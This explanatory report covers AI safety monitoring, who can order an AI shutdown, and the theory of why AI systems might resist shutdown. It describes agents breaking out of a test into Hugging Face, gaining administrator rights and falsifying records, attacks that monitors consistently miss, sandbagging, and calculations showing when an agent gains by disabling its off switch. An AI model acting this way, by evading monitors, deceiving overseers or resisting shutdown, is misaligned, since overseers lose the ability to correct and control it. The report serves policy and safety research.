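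A second check can remove many false alarms, but it may also discard real ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a small trial of the second stage of its monitoring. Staff planted five transcripts from a simulated-attack exercise in a day's traffic. The second stage, which normally discards 95 percent of what the first stage flags, passed on four of them. A later version cut false alarms about 185-fold but lost more than half of the real cases in two of Anthropic's tests, according to thezvi. The table applies roughly these figures to the million sessions, and its last row assumes that half of the real alerts are passed on.

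| Set-up | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Dangerous sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Second check keeps 80% of real alerts and removes 95% of false ones | 72 | 500 | 13% | 28 |
| Second check keeps 50% of real alerts and cuts false ones 185-fold | 45 | 54 | 45% | 55 |

The setup in the last row misses the most sessions, but it may be the best choice when few people are available to read alerts. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 transcripts a week. If they took 50 alerts at random each week from the monitor alone, they would see about one real alert every two weeks. Adding the milder second check would raise that to about 6 a week, and adding the strict one would raise it to about 23.

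These figures are rough. Five planted transcripts are far too few to establish a rate of 80 percent, and the true rate could easily be 40 or 95 percent. The calculation also assumes that the second check clears harmless sessions that fooled the first monitor as reliably as it clears any others. If both are similar models reading the same text, they will tend to make the same mistakes. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of evidence, such as probes, transcripts and network records.

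### What developers report about their monitors

Monitors catch most of the simulated misbehaviour in developers' tests, but some kinds get through much more often than others. In most of the test sets that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, its first-stage monitors flagged about 70 to 100 percent of cases. They also flagged about 1 percent of ordinary traffic, so the numbers in the example are realistic. An outside tester from METR found some approaches that evaded the monitors far more often. Anthropic expects the monitors to be weak at detecting strategic sandbagging.

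Figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were lower. Axios reported that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. These errors were far from random, because if the monitoring had an even chance of catching each attack on each run, it would have missed fewer than one in a thousand attacks all ten times.

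This weakens one of the arguments for relying on monitors. Anthropic thinks a model that attempted something harmful would probably do so more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. But the extra chances don't help if the model keeps doing something the monitors always miss.

OpenAI gave a less precise account in July. It replayed a small set of past incidents with its new safeguards, which caught considerably more of them than the old safeguards had. OpenAI judged all the incidents they missed to be low in severity, but it did not publish what share the new safeguards caught.

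A catch rate also applies only where a monitor is running. In April, Anthropic's main monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which had separate monitors. It also did not cover most evaluations, and all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during evaluations. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. By then, the earliest of the first three incidents found had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth happened in January but came to light only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR.

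Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a new monitor for them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic then searched the 481 million transcripts that Goodfire mentions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is a good result, although by September Anthropic knew what to look for.

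## Who can order a shutdown, and under what rules?

Usually only the company that runs an AI system can order it to stop, under rules the company wrote itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published such rules, and since 2023 each has made its commitments depend partly on what competitors do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to force a model off the European market. A bill in the U.S. Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an emergency shutdown.

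### Planning a stop in advance

The plan O'Brien and colleagues drew up in 2023 is still a good guide to what a company has to settle before an emergency. It is adapted from the way computer security teams respond to break-ins and has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

The company makes most of the hard decisions in advance, including which events will trigger a response, who will be on the response team and who may decide what. It also has to arrange backups for customers who cannot do without the service, and its contracts with them have to give it the right to interrupt that service. In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting and moves everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

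During monitoring, analysts sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", which are accurate alerts about approved activity such as a planned security test. If an incident is real, the company notifies the authorities and other developers, works out how severe the incident is, restricts the model and switches customers who rely on it to their backups. During recovery, the company repairs and tests the model before restoring service.

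O'Brien and colleagues use an invented case to show how quickly a company might run through milder restrictions and reach a full withdrawal. Attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat the company's filters, and the company's model begins to explain how to develop airborne rabies. The company automatically bans the users it catches, but it can't repair the filters fast enough. It considers keeping the model available to trusted customers, but attackers could hack into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

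O'Brien and colleagues describe how other industries divide the authority to stop an operation, but they do not recommend who should have the authority to stop a model. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the manufacturer or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, and regulators reviewed the board's findings before the trial resumed.

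The vaccine procedure would suit AI well because it makes stopping easy and restarting hard. An outside reviewer might have questioned OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on July 7.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a stricter procedure after the July incident. When one of its monitors detects something concerning in an agent's reasoning or actions, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

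Under this rule, the alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 should have led to a pause by about 13:00, even with a slow notification. Responders began stopping the tests more than four hours after that.

Read literally, the rule would also have required a pause on June 27. It exempts only false alerts, and that day's alert was accurate, though staff in effect treated it as a benign positive.

Parts of the procedure were unfinished when OpenAI described it in August. The company was still working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered a page, and on tools to find and halt a given type of test across the company. It also still had to clarify who could pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. In a September 2 letter, OpenAI told two House Democrats that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated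 shutdown capability* (2026). The company did not give them the logs of the July incident.

### What companies promise about stopping

The 30-minute rule covers an agent that is already misbehaving. Companies' safety frameworks govern whether they will stop developing a model because it has become too capable, and the commitments in those frameworks have weakened.

Anthropic's change drew the most attention. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

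Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still listed this version as current on December 2.

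The policy still contains two commitments to delay. Both apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

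Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when the temptation to continue would be greatest. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision. If their case for continuing relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

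The blogger Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. He says some of them now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic pushed back training of a model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says the delay applied to the model's public release, with limits on use by employees. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

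This delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes stop without a binding commitment, but the critics worry about a time when stopping would cost it far more. Anthropic chose when to begin the delay and can choose when to end it, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the news.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their commitments conditional. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of a model that remained at the "critical" risk level after safeguards. The April 2025 version still calls for a halt if a model reaches the critical threshold before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But it allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

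Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing deployment or development, or taking other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

This makes some sense, because one company pausing alone may achieve little. But each company has to judge its competitors' safeguards from outside, and each can cite the others as a reason to continue. Anthropic concludes in its policy that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would probably do this job best.

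### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law was written to let an official shut down an AI model. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that a president who wanted to restrict AI training would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create a specific power to order a shutdown. His draft is dated July 13, 2026, the day Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told the public about that incident eight days later, so Lieu did not write the draft in response to it.

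The U.S. House bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use. A company that only publishes its weights for download may also fall outside it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update these definitions every year.

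Each covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not mention training. It would require a report within 15 days after the company becomes aware of any of four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
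- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exception makes sense because researchers deliberately set up situations in which a model might resist shutdown, and they would do less of this work if every result counted as an emergency.

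After an incident, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and officials would check through audits or inspections. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and it could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no procedure for approving a restart.

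Violations of the emergency provisions could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the higher fine could ruin it. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, paying the fine might be cheaper than stopping. The secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could sue.

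The bill's larger limitation is that the secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, not when a system gains dangerous capabilities. If a company's tests showed that a new model could help novices build biological weapons, the secretary could not issue an order based on that result alone.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, but the next Congress could take it up again.

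### How the bill would have applied to the July incident

OpenAI would be a covered company, but it could argue that no covered incident took place because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test. Regulators could reply that the test ended when the agents left the isolated environment, and that nobody can test a model on another company's servers without that company's consent. The bill does not define "structured testing", so a court might have to decide. Anthropic, Meta and Google could make the same argument as OpenAI, because their models also broke into real systems during tests.

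Another difficulty is that the agents were trying to pass the test, as OpenAI wanted, though by means it had not approved. The bill's examples of unintended goals include changing safety restrictions without permission, which probably describes what the agents did. Some also falsified records, which might count as concealment. No published account of the incident reports deaths or damage of $100 million.

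The bill may apply more clearly to the early events than to the break-in. In May, OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet against their settings. This began during training, which is not obviously a form of testing. For each later sign, the table shows when a report would have been due if the sign had counted as a covered incident and OpenAI had recognised it as one.

| OpenAI became aware of | Date | Report due | By the time of the deadline |
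|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access | About May 26 | June 10 | The breach was still a month away |
| Agents probing the network | June 27 | July 12 | The breach had begun the day before |
| Agents with administrator rights | July 5 | July 20 | Hugging Face had ended the breach, and OpenAI was stopping the test |
| The likely link to Hugging Face | July 20 | August 4 | OpenAI had shut down the last version it reported |

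A 15-day deadline would therefore have helped only if the team that saw the May events had understood their importance. Officials would also have needed to recognize from the report that a message board in a software service warranted an emergency order.

The power to verify a shutdown might have been more useful. On July 23, OpenAI staff reported that all work involving the model's family had ended, but the company shut down another version six days later. Under an emergency order, government inspectors would have had a reason to check the first report, and the company a strong incentive to make it accurate.

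### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission already has some of the authority that the American bill would create. Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also require safeguards before an accident happens if its own evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

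The power applies to what companies sell in Europe, so a developer could keep using a withdrawn model in its own laboratories. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the main model behind the July incident was never placed on the market. The Commission might have had a stronger claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that powered a small share of the agents.

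Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that it is unclear which incidents legally count as serious. The Act's general definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A break-in that exposes passwords and source code does not obviously qualify. The AI Office does not publish its decisions, so outsiders do not know whether it has used any of these powers.

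### What the state laws leave out

In 2024, two years before the federal bill, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

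SB 1047 was broader than the federal bill in that it expressly covered training, but it did not let any agency order an emergency shutdown. The attorney general could have asked a court to act against a company that broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how risky their use was.

California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. If New York's law had been in force and the June 27 alert had qualified as a critical safety incident, OpenAI's report would have been due on June 30, 11 days before the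 breach began.

Neither law requires a company to be able to shut down its models or lets an official order a shutdown. A company could publish a framework that doesn't provide for a halt and still comply.

| Rule | Must the developer be able to shut the model down? | Who can order a stop? | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | 15 days |
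| EU AI Act | No specific duty for general-purpose models | European Commission, for the European market | Without undue delay |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, including training | A court, at the attorney general's request | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody under this law | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | No | Nobody under this law | 72 hours |

### Objections to government shutdown orders

An official who has the power to stop an AI system could misuse that power, for instance to punish a company that had criticised the government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports giving the government power to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against overly broad powers.

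This worry is justified for the federal bill as drafted. A coding assistant that cheats to make a program pass its checks is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Models do this often, so almost any large developer could have had a covered incident. The secretary must keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and the company can go to court. But the order takes effect at once, and the company could lose many of its customers before a court ruled. A narrower definition of loss of control and an expiry date on each order would help.

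Shutdown orders can also hurt people who depend on the system. The federal bill would require regulators to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backups. That would not help much if customers had no backup ready, so backups have to be in place before the order.

Others fear that regulation will let less careful countries get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down but rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. The objection is much weaker against an order to stop one malfunctioning system than against a halt to all development.

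*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. In September, the administration signed an accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Companies can adopt voluntary rules faster than Congress can pass a law, but they can also drop them, as Anthropic did in February.

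Officials may also know too little to make a good decision. According to Johnson, Amodei proposes that Congress let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause in training is warranted. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic has already admitted METR and two other organisations on these terms. Such evaluators could tell officials about a problem long before a formal report was due, if the law allowed them to.

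Even well-informed officials will probably be too slow to stop an agent that can do serious damage within hours. They would have to learn of the incident, consult two other parts of the government and send an order to the company, whose staff would still have to carry it out. A government order is better suited to the days that follow, when a company has failed to stop a system or wants to restart it too soon.

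## Why might an AI system resist being shut down?

An AI system that pursues a goal may resist shutdown because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. It could resist for this reason without having a survival instinct or any hostility toward its operators. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, and many theorists expect more resistance as systems become more capable. Philosophers disagree about how far the theorists' argument applies.

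In this literature, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it acts as though it does, so the argument does not depend on whether machines have feelings.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

Since 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro has used the example of a chess-playing robot to explain why an AI system might resist being shut down. If the robot's goal is to play well, it should try to stay on, because "being turned off means that you play no chess" (Omohundro 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*). *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an earlier piece on his website, answers the common objection that people can always unplug the robot by arguing that a robot that expects someone to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to stop that person permanently. A goal that consists only of playing chess gives no negative weight to murder.

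The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off switch helps it complete the task. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea, known as instrumental convergence: some things are useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources.

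Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, and being shut down first is worth 0. The agent expects a shutdown with probability 0.3. It could disable the switch, which would certainly work but would cost 1 in time and effort. Its two options are worth

**leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 10 = 7**

**disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9.**

The agent does better by disabling the switch, as it does whenever the probability of shutdown times the value of the task is greater than the value it loses by disabling the switch. Here that product is 3, so the agent would leave the switch alone if it would lose more than 3 by disabling it.

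These numbers cover only the task. If the agent also counted interfering with its operators as a loss of more than 2, it would leave the switch alone. Much of the dispute is about whether real agents will have an aversion to interfering and whether it will be strong enough.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The example assumes one particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what an agent would do under most possible goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, set by a reward function that represents its goal. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state the agent can enter but never leave.

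They define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions *R*:

**POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]**

V\* is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent cannot control it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

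If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, since the agent gets whatever reward that state carries. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there offers more options and so has a higher power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. To define "most" goals, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in the kitchen or at its charging dock, and the rewards for staying there are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off carries the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. With 999 alternatives to being off and all rewards different, avoiding shutdown would be optimal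 in 999 out of every 1,000 orders.

In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

The proof covers optimal agents in finite environments. The researchers acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their environment, and that designers choose reward functions deliberately. They expect the main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases, and they conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove either claim.

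### Thornley's button

A theorem by Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, avoids counting goals. It concerns one agent and a shutdown button that people might press. The agent can prevent the press, leave the button alone or try to get it pressed. In this first theorem, tampering costs nothing and changes only the odds of a press. With invented odds and the values from the earlier example, the options look like this:

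| Option | Chance that the button is pressed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 5% | 9.5 |
| Leave | 30% | 7 |
| Press | 90% | 1 |

Thornley's proof does not need numerical values. It needs six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care whether it tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
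- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are consistent: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

An agent looking one step ahead compares three options. Because it does not care about the tampering itself, the options differ only in how likely the agent is to stay on. An agent that prefers to stay on will therefore prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, since that gives it the best chance of staying on. An agent that prefers to be off will press the button or get someone to press it.

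An agent that doesn't care whether its shutdown button is pressed would have no reason to tamper with it, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that it is hard for an agent to be both indifferent and useful. Suppose an agent discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, it can find between 0 and 5 facts in either, and it prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are then 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent between the runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it may care whether the button is pressed.

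The third theorem is about how much an agent will give up to tamper with its shutdown. A useful agent has to be somewhat patient, for instance by giving up 50 facts now to find 101 facts at the next step. If it would otherwise be shut down before that next step, the same agent will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. More patient agents will give up more. This is awkward for developers, who want agents patient enough to work on long projects.

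Thornley intends the theorems to guide designers, since an agent that reliably does not interfere with the shutdown button must violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions.

### The timing problem

If a system has a reason to stay on, a plan to shut it down once it reaches a capability threshold may fail. Conitzer (2026) explains in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that by the time people recognise a dangerous level of ability, the system may already be able to prevent the shutdown. Before that point, the developer can stop the system but has no test result that would justify doing so.

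Some dangerous capabilities would also help an AI system resist shutdown, which makes resistance more likely. An agent that can break into computers, for example, might use that skill to disable its off switch or copy itself elsewhere. In the earlier testing example, the warning level was 65 points, 15 below the dangerous level. If a model could block its own shutdown at 70 points, the warning level would have to fall to 55 to keep the same margin. Many ordinary products might score that high, and a company would be reluctant to stop them all.

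A system that wanted to avoid shutdown would also have a reason to score badly on purpose when tested for dangerous capabilities. A developer that used the results to decide whether to shut the system down would be relying on that system to try its best.

The July incident showed that AI agents can gain the ability to resist shutdown before their developer notices. OpenAI's agents held administrator rights for more than a week before the company found out. They are not known to have tried to avoid shutdown, but if they had wanted to, they would have had time to prepare.

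*Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a young AI might act too early because it expects people to build a rival. A failed attempt would at least warn the developer, but it would be unwise to count on one because a system that doesn't expect a rival could wait.

### Do most goals favour staying on?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that self-preservation follows from having almost any goal, because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because the money isn't worth the effort to him.

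In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any single choice between two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because Sia may care about anything, including how an outcome comes about, so for every set of desires that favours disabling an off switch, another favours leaving it alone.

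The odds change when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia can either be off or stay on and then pick from nine further outcomes. There is only a one-in-ten chance that being off is its favourite of the ten. Gallow accepts that Sia would therefore lean towards actions that allow more choices later, but he denies that this amounts to self-preservation. In his example, Sia will probably choose to play Russian roulette, which has a 1-in-6 chance of killing it but offers the same choice again if it survives, over a safe option that ends the game.

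The example works because the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing more to choose. With an off switch, it is the shutdown that ends the choices, so the same bias works against shutdown. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, and he notes that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change them. Developers would often want to stop a misbehaving system for exactly that purpose. (Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute this bias too, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

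Gallow warns more generally that a bias can be very small. For example, a person who is asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies in defense of the convergence thesis. An agent that stays on can usually get the same result as if it were off by doing nothing, so staying on keeps the options it would have had and normally adds more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it.

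Tarsney admits that this idealises the choice. In practice, one option rarely includes everything another makes possible, and it is often impossible to say which gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The idealisation is least accurate when an agent must disobey to stay on. If the agent cares about obeying, disabling a switch and then doing nothing is different from accepting shutdown. Tarsney's result therefore supports the claim that survival is useful, but it does not show what an agent will do to survive.

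Turner and colleagues' theorem has a more serious problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. It would follow that developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. This seems absurd because a real agent would see that all these states are much the same. But in that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what a real agent will do.

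This objection succeeds against the counting argument, but it doesn't affect the coffee robot example. That robot also has a reason to avoid Dreamland, because there is no coffee to deliver there. An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown when its goal requires it to do something in the outside world. Gallow gives the example of a robot that must deliver milk as soon as possible and would only lose time by hoarding resources. It still has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way to the house, but not after it has delivered the milk.

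So the claim about most possible goals is weak evidence about real systems, but the older argument still applies to any agent with unfinished work. How hard the agent would resist depends on its other goals.

### What happens when someone asks it to stop?

Thorstad's central objection is that agents can have several goals at once. Money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To conclude that an agent will resist shutdown, we need to know all its goals and how it weighs them.

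Thorstad's second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), concentrates on cases in which continuing would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. He argues that such a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent might have, so the theorists must further assume that the agent places little or no value on human welfare, or that something else outweighs it. Neither assumption follows from the claim that survival is useful.

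Thorstad also thinks that Thornley leaves out the request to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. If the agent cares about people's wishes, disobeying a request is worse for it than tampering with a button that nobody has mentioned, which violates Thornley's third assumption.

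A shutdown request is also evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose the agent from the first example learns that its operators are about to shut it down, and concludes that continuing has a 10 percent chance of causing harm it values at −100. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −2, so the agent does better to accept shutdown, which is worth 0.

This works only if the agent counts the harm as a loss and treats the request as evidence of danger. If operators often stop agents for routine maintenance, a request is weak evidence of danger. If the agent sees only a 0.1 percent chance of the same harm, disabling the switch is worth about 8.9, so it resists. Thorstad would let people express how serious their concern is, which should help when they know there is a danger, but less when they only vaguely suspect one.

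Thornley questions whether training can reliably make agents averse to tampering with the shutdown button. Training can punish an agent for blocking the button, but the agent could also mislead the people who might press it, build a decoy or get another agent to interfere. Developers could train against each of these methods and still not know whether the agent had learned to avoid tampering in general or only to avoid those methods.

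The aversion may also be too weak. In the first example, an aversion worth 5 is enough, because disabling the switch is then worth only 4, compared with 7 for leaving it alone. But if the task is worth 100 instead of 10, disabling the switch is worth 94, compared with 70 for leaving it alone. An agent that left the switch alone on low-value tasks in training could therefore disable it when given a high-value one.

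Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. His dog doesn't always obey him, he writes, "but he will not eat me". He makes a similar point against a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training does nothing to determine an agent's goals in situations it has never encountered. Thorstad argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

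Thorstad is right that training carries over to new situations, and the assumption that every goal consistent with training is equally likely describes current models poorly. But models can also know a rule and break it. To support his case, Thorstad asks GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refuses for sensible reasons. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a long task. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a narrow goal, despite whatever they had learned about other people's property.

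That is still far from ignoring an emphatic warning about a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that an agent would do so. This last step of the argument depends on what values training produces, and theorems about arbitrary goals cannot determine that.

### How much resistance would matter?

Thorstad asks whether an agent would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, because he is testing an argument about existential risk. Shutdown resistance can be a problem for developers even if the answer is no. Thorstad doubts that critics would contest the weaker claim that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations.

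If even that weaker claim is true, a plan that depends on speed could fail. In the first section's example, the operators stopped an agent 10 hours before it would have copied itself out of the company. It would have escaped if it had delayed them by 10 hours, perhaps by deleting a log or giving a misleading answer. An agent could do this just to finish its task, without planning to harm people or understanding what its success would lead to.

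Developers can influence some of the numbers in the first calculation. If the chance of shutdown is 0.3 and disabling the switch loses the agent 1 unit of value, the agent would leave the switch alone when the task is worth less than about 3.3, so shorter and smaller tasks give it less reason to resist. Protecting the switch better increases the loss from disabling it, but this effect will weaken as models improve, because a more capable agent will find the same switch easier to disable.

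## Can an AI system be designed to accept shutdown?

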